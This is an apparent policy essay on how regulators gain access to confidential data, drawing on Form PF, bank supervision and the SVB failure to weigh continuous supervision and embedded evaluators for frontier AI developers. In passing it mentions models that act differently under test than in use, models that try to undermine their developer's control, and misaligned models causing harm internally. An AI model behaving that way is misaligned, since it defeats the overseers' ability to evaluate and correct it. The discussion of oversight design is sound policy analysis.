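The SEC's examiners use Form PF to choose which advisers to inspect and to prepare for the visits. SEC economists publish quarterly statistics that combine many funds, so readers can follow total borrowing without learning any one fund's strategy. Government researchers used the filings to study the turmoil of March 2020, when hedge funds sold large amounts of US government debt. In 2018 the SEC fined 13 advisers $75,000 each for repeatedly failing to submit the form.

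Detecting risks to the whole financial system has been harder to sustain, because it requires several agencies to work on the same data. The oversight council set up a working group on hedge funds in 2016, but it did not last, and the council had to re-establish it in 2021, even though the filings had kept arriving in between.

Confidential data therefore needs an office that has to analyse it for a particular purpose and explain what it did. Dodd-Frank partly meets this need by requiring the SEC to tell Congress each year how it has used the filings. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services but does not name a decision that the summaries should inform. The state could, for instance, require the office to compare each summary with the previous one and refer unexplained changes to the attorney general. Without a task like this, the office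 could leave the summaries unread, and nobody outside it would know.

### The delayed expansion of Form PF

In February 2024 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, agreed to make Form PF more detailed, but advisers have not yet had to comply. Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date for Amendments* lists the deadline's successive extensions from March 2025 to June 2025, October 2025, October 2026 and then July 2027. The two agencies set the latest date in *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers*, a rule they adopted in August 2026.

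The agencies are using the time to consider dropping some of the amendments. According to Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026), they did not want advisers to spend money on new reporting systems that might soon become unnecessary. When they postponed the deadline in September 2025, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw accused her colleagues of delaying the amendments for "as long as it takes" to undo them, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*. In April 2026, the agencies proposed to modify or eliminate parts of the amendments.

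The proposal would also free about 1,700 advisers, or 43% of the total, from filing and let 390 hedge fund managers report once a year, according to *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%* (Chmiel, 2026). Small advisers can fairly object to the cost, since few could endanger the financial system alone. But many small funds can make the same trade and sell at the same time, which regulators would find harder to see without their filings. Annual reports are also a poor fit for hedge funds, which can change their positions completely in a few days.

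Outsiders can't easily judge this trade-off when filings are confidential, because they have never seen the individual filings and don't know which ones regulators found useful. Researchers, insurers and consumer groups can examine the reports published under NHTSA's crash order and tell the agency what they would lose without them. Most of the comments NHTSA received in 2026 supported keeping the order. In a confidential system, the agency itself has to show that the filings are useful, for example by publishing how many inspections or investigations began with one.

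## Continuous examination of banks and proposals to copy it for AI

NHTSA and the SEC get much of their information about companies from reports the companies send them. American bank supervisors receive reports too, but they can also read a bank's internal records, question its staff and press it to change its practices even when it has broken no rule. Some researchers want governments to supervise frontier AI developers in a similar way. Studies suggest that closer examination makes banks safer. However, examiners found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) before it collapsed in March 2023 and had not made the bank fix them.

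### How bank examination works

Three federal agencies examine banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines many state-chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises other state banks and the holding companies that own banks. An examiner can ask for a loan file without suspecting a violation. The OCC and FDIC's joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), calls this general right to inspect "visitorial powers", which let officials raise a concern before a bank has broken the law.

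Officials need this access because a bank can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* gives an example from early international capital rules. Banks had to hold capital against promises to lend for more than a year, but not against shorter promises, so many credit lines came to last just under a year and banks carried more risk than regulators had intended. Some banks now reportedly give customers informal assurances of credit, which do not appear in any filing but which an examiner inside the bank may notice. An AI developer could similarly train a model just below a compute threshold.

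Supervisors pay more attention to larger banks. All banks file regular financial reports, and the largest also send some risk figures every day. The FDIC examines small banks every 12 or 18 months, while dedicated teams follow the largest banks all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors also run "horizontal" examinations, which compare how several banks handle the same problem. The OCC keeps some examiners permanently in bank offices, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

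Supervisors usually rate a bank once a year, in confidence. They score its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank an overall score. The initials give the system its name, CAMELS. A bank with a poor score pays more for deposit insurance and may need approval to appoint directors or senior managers. Congress also requires a bank to have a good score to belong to the same corporate group as an investment bank.

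Examiners describe specific problems in written "matters requiring attention" (MRAs) and tell the bank to correct them. An MRA carries no immediate penalty, but if the bank does not correct the problem, supervisors can lower its rating, delay a merger or start formal enforcement. They can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its managers or, in the worst cases, end its deposit insurance.

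Supervisors did not always have these intermediate options. In the nineteenth century, the OCC could close a national bank that broke the law, but it had little else to threaten the bank with, and closing a bank also hurt local borrowers. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. An AI supervisor whose only power was to ban a model would be in a similar position to the early OCC, because developers could reasonably doubt that it would use that power over, say, a badly designed safety test.

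### Whether examination makes banks safer

Supervisors tend to spend more time on banks that already worry them, so simply comparing banks that get more attention with those that get less could make supervision look harmful. Two studies that Tarullo cites avoid this problem by using differences in attention that had little to do with a bank's condition.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. One regional supervisory office moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost much of its staff, so the thrifts it oversaw received less scrutiny for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. These thrifts took more risks than those in other regions.

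Supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, but a bank that ranks near the top in one district may be no bigger than a mid-sized bank in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used this variation to compare similar banks. Those with a high local rank held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

The thrift study shows what can happen when examiners leave, and the later one suggests that extra attention helps even where supervision already exists. Tarullo thinks the research as a whole supports the view that supervision has made banking safer, though the results vary. Most of the researchers have ties to the banking agencies, which gives them access to confidential ratings that outsiders cannot check. Tarullo points out that even if supervision makes banks safer on average, supervisors may not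 be able to catch a serious weakness in a bank that complies with the rules. One recent study he cites found that examiners are more lenient during booms, which is a bad sign for supervising an industry growing as fast as AI.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served start-ups and technology companies and was the 16th largest bank in the United States. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had invested much of that money in long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Accounting rules let it ignore most of that loss as long as it planned to keep the bonds until they matured. It reported $15 billion in equity at the end of 2022, but Tarullo notes that its equity was about minus $3 billion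 at market prices.

After the failure, the Federal Reserve published many of its confidential records on the bank, which was unusual. *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) uses those records to list the bank's CAMELS ratings, which the table shows alongside events at the bank.

| Date | At the bank | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to May 2021 | Over 90% of deposits uninsured; large holdings of long-term bonds | Rated liquidity 1 and the bank overall 2 in every examination |
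| June 2021 | Sought to buy Boston Private, which also relied on large uninsured deposits | Approved the purchase |
| July 2022 | Fell short in its own liquidity stress test | Took no action; may have accepted the bank's explanation |
| August 2022 | Bond losses growing as interest rates rose | Lowered management and overall ratings to 3, liquidity to 2 |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year | Noted in an internal memo that a forced sale of bonds would be a problem |

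On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

At that point SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Examiners clearly had access to the bank. SVB had also made some of the most important information public by disclosing the losses on its bonds in a footnote to its accounts.

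But examiners did not understand everything they saw. Tarullo found that they focused on SVB's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to its actual liquidity, which was getting worse. The published records do not show that they grasped how badly rising interest rates could hurt the bank. They seem to have been reassured by the government's backing of the bonds SVB held. That backing made default unlikely but did not protect the bonds' market price.

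Supervisors were also slow to act on problems they did recognise. When SVB's own models produced worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions and kept its investments, and supervisors did not respond firmly. An AI developer could similarly rewrite a safety test that its model had failed. An examiner would have to notice the change, understand why it mattered and be willing to object.

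### Competing explanations for the failure

The Federal Reserve published its own account seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, criticised SVB's managers but also wrote that "supervisors failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023). Barr partly attributed this reluctance to a 2018 law that relaxed oversight of banks with less than $250 billion in assets (Fortune, 2023). The Federal Reserve had also loosened its rules in 2019.

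Rosengren and Comati trace SVB's dependence on uninsured deposits and long-term bonds back about 15 years. Low interest rates made this strategy very profitable, and for a decade SVB's share of uninsured deposits was close to the 99th percentile of regional banks. In their view, American supervisors tend to act when a bank loses money rather than when it takes the risk. On their evidence, the 2018 law only partly explains SVB's failure, because examiners had already let the same risks build up for years. But they also argue that the stress tests the law removed would probably have forced SVB to change.

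*How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (Feldberg, Mott and Cetina, 2025) puts more of the blame on the rules. This is reasonable, because SVB's reported capital was well above the legal minimum. An examiner who wanted the bank to hold more would have had to argue that the official measure was misleading. American Action Forum, a think tank, emphasises inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Those increases did cause the losses, but they affected every bank, and most survived.

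Tarullo looks at examiners' incentives. Senior officials give examiners a list of priorities, which gradually becomes a checklist. An examiner who pursues a risk that is not on the list has less time for the listed ones and may be overruled. If the bank hears about the overruling, it may stop taking that examiner seriously. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether they worry about being blamed for a bank failure. They mostly answered that a failure was unlikely and far off, while displeasing their superiors would hurt their careers immediately. At SVB, senior officials also seem to have made it harder for examiners to start formal enforcement.

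This explanation has the most direct lesson for AI, because a law could give officials full access to a developer without giving them any reason to challenge the developer. But the explanation is hard to prove. The published reviews include little about discussions among SVB's supervisors, so outsiders cannot tell how often an examiner raised the right concern and was overruled.

The Federal Reserve is reviewing the case again. In March, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, had hired an outside firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* names the firm as Starling and describes the first inquiry as rushed and limited in scope. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's independence because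 of its links to Randal Quarles, who led the 2019 loosening of the rules.

### Narrower findings since 2025

Bank regulators appointed by President Trump have limited what examiners can demand. The new OCC and FDIC rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). It sets different tests for different responses:

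- Examiners can issue an MRA if an imprudent practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law.
- To call a practice "unsafe or unsound", which can justify a formal order, they must show that material financial harm is likely or has already happened.
- They can mention any other weakness as a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore.

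Both main tests also cover practices that put the deposit insurance fund at material risk.

Supporters of the rule complained that too many findings concerned paperwork and other non-financial matters. Critics replied that poor procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that officials who wait until harm is likely may be too late to prevent it. The OCC and FDIC rejected this criticism, arguing that examiners could have used the new MRA test against SVB in 2022 because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable.

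The agencies may be right about that, and Tarullo agrees that examiners sometimes pay too much attention to procedures. But SVB's examiners had more freedom to issue findings in 2022 than the new rule allows, and they still did not make the bank deal with its interest rate risk. A stricter test for issuing findings would not have made them more willing to act.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Tarullo describes other cutbacks at the Federal Reserve. Under a November 2025 change, a large bank with "deficient" governance and controls can still count as "well managed" if its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. Since April 2026, staff have needed specific approval for each horizontal examination. The Federal Reserve also plans to cut its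 supervision staff by 30%.

A similar test would be a poor fit for AI developers. Suppose an examiner found that a company rarely checked what its internal models were doing. The examiner would have no reliable way to show that this weakness in procedure was likely to cause material harm, yet officials would want the company to fix it early.

### Proposals to supervise AI developers

Wills argues that supervision should be a condition of training frontier models because their risks are uncertain. Detailed rules written today could soon be out of date, and they might restrict harmless work, because many of the most serious risks are still speculative. But governments that wait may miss the first signs of danger. Wills argues that supervisors could watch for those signs and build expertise without having to write a rule for every possible risk.

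Officials who can ask for anything need discretion over what to ask for and good information to decide when to step in. Wills expects supervisors to begin by spreading good safety practices from one developer to the others. Besides delaying a release, they could later order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a company's licence. Companies would have a reason to be open because they could expect lighter oversight in return. Supervisors would also learn about internal deployment. However, companies may not always know what officials expect of them.

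In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work. The goal must also be important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision must have a realistic chance of achieving it. Wills believes frontier AI meets these conditions.

A related model is dedicated continuous supervision, in which each developer would have its own government team that followed the company all year instead of concentrating on new releases. Officials could be based inside the company, as resident inspectors are at American nuclear power plants, but this may not be necessary for AI. A team could read most of the evidence from its own offices and visit the company when it needed to study a model's weights or internal workings, so that no copy of the model had to leave the building.

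The team could see whatever evidence the company's own safety staff relied on, including logs, a model's written reasoning and versions of the model without safeguards. It would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Some data would arrive continuously for software to check. The team would also occasionally investigate one subject in depth, for example by trying to repeat a surprising safety test.

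Continuous examination of AI developers would be expensive, but only a few companies are at the frontier, and they could pay for it through fees, as banks often do. Examiners would still depend on the developer to select and explain much of the material. Staff who wanted to hide something could also discuss it in person and leave no record. Regular contact would probably make such secrets harder to keep, though it would also increase the risk of regulatory capture.

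### How far the banking comparison holds

Tarullo points out that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an inspector can measure a factory's pollution. Regulators instead use substitutes that most people in the industry understand, such as capital and liquidity. These measures were misleading for SVB, but analysts could recalculate them using market prices. AI has no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, and a model may act differently in a test than in real use. This strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules, but it also gives a developer more room to dispute an examiner's conclusions.

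Supervisors can also learn from a long history of bank failures, including more than 500 in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Since 1991, an inspector general has had to investigate every failure that causes a material loss (currently more than $50 million) to the deposit insurance fund. The investigators can read confidential files and interview the supervisors. Congress could require a similar review after every serious AI incident. Otherwise, the public might never learn whether officials had known about the danger.

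With only half a dozen frontier developers, governments could afford a team for each one, whereas the FDIC alone supervised 2,700 banks in March 2026. But having so few companies makes it much harder to say what is normal. Bank supervisors can compare a bank with many others and see when it is unusual, as SVB was. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the banking studies with so few companies to compare.

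Deposit insurance gives bank supervisors a further advantage. The government guarantees customers' money, so it has a reason to examine banks and can threaten to withdraw the guarantee. AI developers do not depend on an equivalent guarantee. Wills's licence would give supervisors some of the same influence, but Congress would first have to create the licence.

Banks and AI developers can both outpace their supervisors. Between 1999 and 2024, the combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies rose from $2.3 trillion to $13.2 trillion, while the number of OCC examiners grew by only about 27%. Tarullo thinks AI tools may eventually be the best way to help examiners keep up. AI developers replace their models so often that a finding that took supervisors several months to agree on might come too late to affect the model it concerned.

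A law can speed up decisions by setting in advance what officials must do when they find a problem. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress required bank regulators to take certain steps whenever a bank's capital fell below set levels. This did not help with SVB, because the bank's reported capital looked healthy until the end. A similar law for AI would need triggers that a company could not avoid by changing how it measured its own risk. One possible trigger is a missed deadline for fixing a serious problem the supervisor has found, since the supervisor sets the deadline and can check for itself whether the developer has met it.

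## Access that developers grant by agreement

Frontier developers already voluntarily let some outsiders examine their work. Government institutes test models before release, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent researchers work inside their offices. These researchers can see far more than developers must report to California or New York. But the developers choose whom to admit, what to show them and how much of it the public may read.

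### Government testing before release

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models under agreements with the developers. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with government institutes and several private groups to test its models. For its o3 model, it gave outside assessors early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and the final release candidates. OpenAI says it lets independent laboratories apply their own methods.

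The public learns the results mainly from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI said in its survey response that it reports outside findings there "where possible and relevant", so the company chooses which findings to include. The two institutes have also published results themselves, beginning with joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. However, an institute that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason to avoid publishing results the developer does not expect.

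An agreement to share information binds only the companies that sign it. In June 2026, Meta was the last large American developer without one, and the US government was reportedly asking it to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). No law allowed officials to compel Meta to do so.

Meta had allowed some outside scrutiny. In February and March it took part in a pilot run by METR, a private nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also approved which non-public facts METR could publish. METR had therefore examined Meta's internal models at least three months before it was reported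 that the US government was still asking to see them.

UK AISI is in a weaker position because the leading developers are American. In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let its own agencies test new models before UK AISI sees them. Both companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the US government, and UK AISI could do little if they agreed. Even a short delay could matter, because if a company has already fixed its release date, each week UK AISI waits is a week less for testing before release.

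### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The two-page document says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

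- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

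The accord could improve what a company's directors know about its models, but it helps officials much less. The external auditor reports to the company's own board, so a regulator would have to ask for the findings. Companies also have a lot of freedom to decide what an auditor may see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their embedded assessors to the accord, but offer them quite different terms.

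The Super Intelligence Force later gave developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. Two of the government's senior security officials, Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, according to Stan. But Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A company that missed the deadline would probably not be fined, but it would face political pressure, as it would if it ignored the October demand to report incidents.

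A company can also meet the deadline just by having an auditor. Officials can easily check whether it has one, but they will find it harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access or expertise to find anything. A company with a few weeks left may choose any auditor who is available and accepts its terms.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to receive most models shortly before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, considers this too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside a company long before customers used it. Some risks depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds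 to warnings, which a tester cannot learn from the model alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic set out its scheme on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

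| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A separate, agreed scope for each organisation |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, but Anthropic decides what fits them | Confidential or other non-public information |
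| Publication | No veto | OpenAI can request delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | None to METR | None to Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's proposal | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

#### What the assessors can see

Anthropic has given the METR team company laptops, office space and internal tools. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

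OpenAI limits each organisation to particular subjects. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developer's control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work more than independent assessment.

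Transluce has published the most detailed terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says that its staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They will also be able to read the models' unedited reasoning, a large number of transcripts from training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team in advance, whereas the European Commission can appoint experts without a provider's approval.

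#### What they can publish

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing a report, but it can require redactions in categories that the two agreed on beforehand. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, confidential legal advice and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic some reason to redact sparingly. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company decides whether a passage belongs in one of the categories.

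Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had broader rights over this report and could redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic's concern about rivals was reasonable, but readers had to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about the company.

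OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that the company cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask to delay publication, which would normally give a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

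The strictest limit applies to internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. Transluce can study these models but cannot publish any results about them. Its full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors will learn more than the public or the government.

#### Who pays, and who can stop it

METR does not accept donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). This removes one way for a developer to pressure it, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work.

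*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not take away at its own discretion. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic cites as its model, do not depend on the bank's consent. OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo cover fixed periods, so OpenAI could end their access without cancelling anything. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If OpenAI disliked the first report, it could offer worse terms for the second or none at all. No American law in force in 2026 would stop it, though it would get bad publicity because it has publicly praised outside assessment.

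### What voluntary access has revealed

Agreements can provide access much faster than legislation or a formal study. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic by mid-October, within about six weeks of Amodei's proposal. The FTC gives a company roughly that long just to answer a 6(b) order.

METR has also learned things that Anthropic's public documents left out. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that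 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was. An official with only the public version would have had no obvious reason to ask about the difference.

Companies may also share rough drafts with a reviewer who cannot sue them. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review that criticised the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It used this material again in a later review, as it explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have been more reluctant to hand over the draft if the FTC had asked for it.

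Despite this openness, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The report relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. A regulator could also have demanded the survey, but might not have noticed what was wrong with it.

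If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the board's safety committee without going to court. This should be quicker than a lawsuit like the one Express Scripts brought against the FTC over the agency's pharmacy report. But OpenAI's executives and directors would be ruling on their own company, whereas Express Scripts' case went to an independent judge.

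### When a developer says no

A developer can grant less access than it voluntarily promised, as OpenAI's scheme shows. Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who want to raise a concern.

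OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz credits the company with choosing credible partners when it didn't have to, but thinks it is retreating from Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. A short pilot is a sensible way to start, and a company may need time to work out how to protect its secrets. But if the access never improves, the assessors cannot hold OpenAI to what Altman said in September.

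The same problem arises when an assessor asks for a particular document. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal and eventually tell the public what it did not get. This may be enough when the document matters little or the refusal would embarrass the company, but it is a weak remedy if the document would be more embarrassing than the refusal. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a provider that refuses.

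Disclosing a developer's refusal publicly also works best if somebody can act on it. An attorney general might use it to decide what to subpoena, or the AI Office might use it to justify running its own tests on a model. Voluntary assessors could therefore help regulators ask better questions, even when the assessors cannot share their evidence.

Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public money would help pay for the evaluators, but a government would need a legal right to send them in if a developer withdrew its consent.

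## Legal limits on what governments can demand

Even if Congress or a state gave officials a right to enter a developer's offices or read its files, the Constitution would limit how they used that right. American courts have long let agencies demand confidential business records without proof of wrongdoing. They are stricter when officials want to make a company state opinions, to publish its trade secrets, or to punish it for something it has said.

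### Searches and document demands

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and courts apply it to demands for documents as well as searches of buildings. The leading case on documents is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to file detailed reports showing that they were obeying an earlier pricing order. The companies called this a fishing expedition, but the Supreme Court sided with the FTC and held that an agency may investigate simply because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

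Under *Morton Salt*, a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The justices were interpreting section 6 of the FTC Act, which the FTC still uses for its studies. They warned that a demand could be unlawful if it were too sweeping and too unrelated to the subject of the inquiry. But they expected a company to ask the agency for reasonable terms before challenging a demand in court, which helps explain why companies usually negotiate.

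In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Court objected that owners could be jailed for refusing without first having a chance to put the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged their duty to keep the registers, so the ruling does not prevent a law requiring AI developers to keep logs.

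The Court recognised an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners cannot expect much privacy from inspectors. It named only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI developers would be hard to add to that list today. A law that placed government evaluators in their offices, as the SAFE AI draft would, should therefore let a company see a judge before it pays a penalty for refusing entry.

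The FTC must ask a court to enforce its investigative demands. Judges rarely refuse, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which is sceptical of federal regulation.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. If a law makes a company take a position on a contested subject, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must have a compelling reason and use the narrowest means available. For commercial speech, such as facts about a product for sale, courts usually apply the more lenient intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly serve a substantial public interest without going further than necessary.

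California's AB 587 made social media companies report to the state twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. It applied strict scrutiny because a company that says what it counts as racism or disinformation is making a political judgement. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) notes that the judges suggested a narrower alternative, in which the state could ask whether a company moderated certain categories of speech without making it define them in a public report.

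A reporting requirement can fail constitutional review even if the government must keep the reports confidential. Another California law required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The attorney general had to keep it confidential. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the same court still held that the requirement "falls well short" of strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions about what could harm children.

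Laws that require factual reports have fared better in court. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price increases to a state agency and supply figures for costs, revenue and profit. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit majority treated these reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular drugs on the market, and it upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, arguing that a company's explanation of its pricing strategy was not commercial speech. *What you don't know can hurt you*, a post on the legal blog Part of the Appeal, interprets the decision to mean that the Ninth Circuit now applies strict scrutiny to mandatory reports to government only if they require a political or ideological statement.

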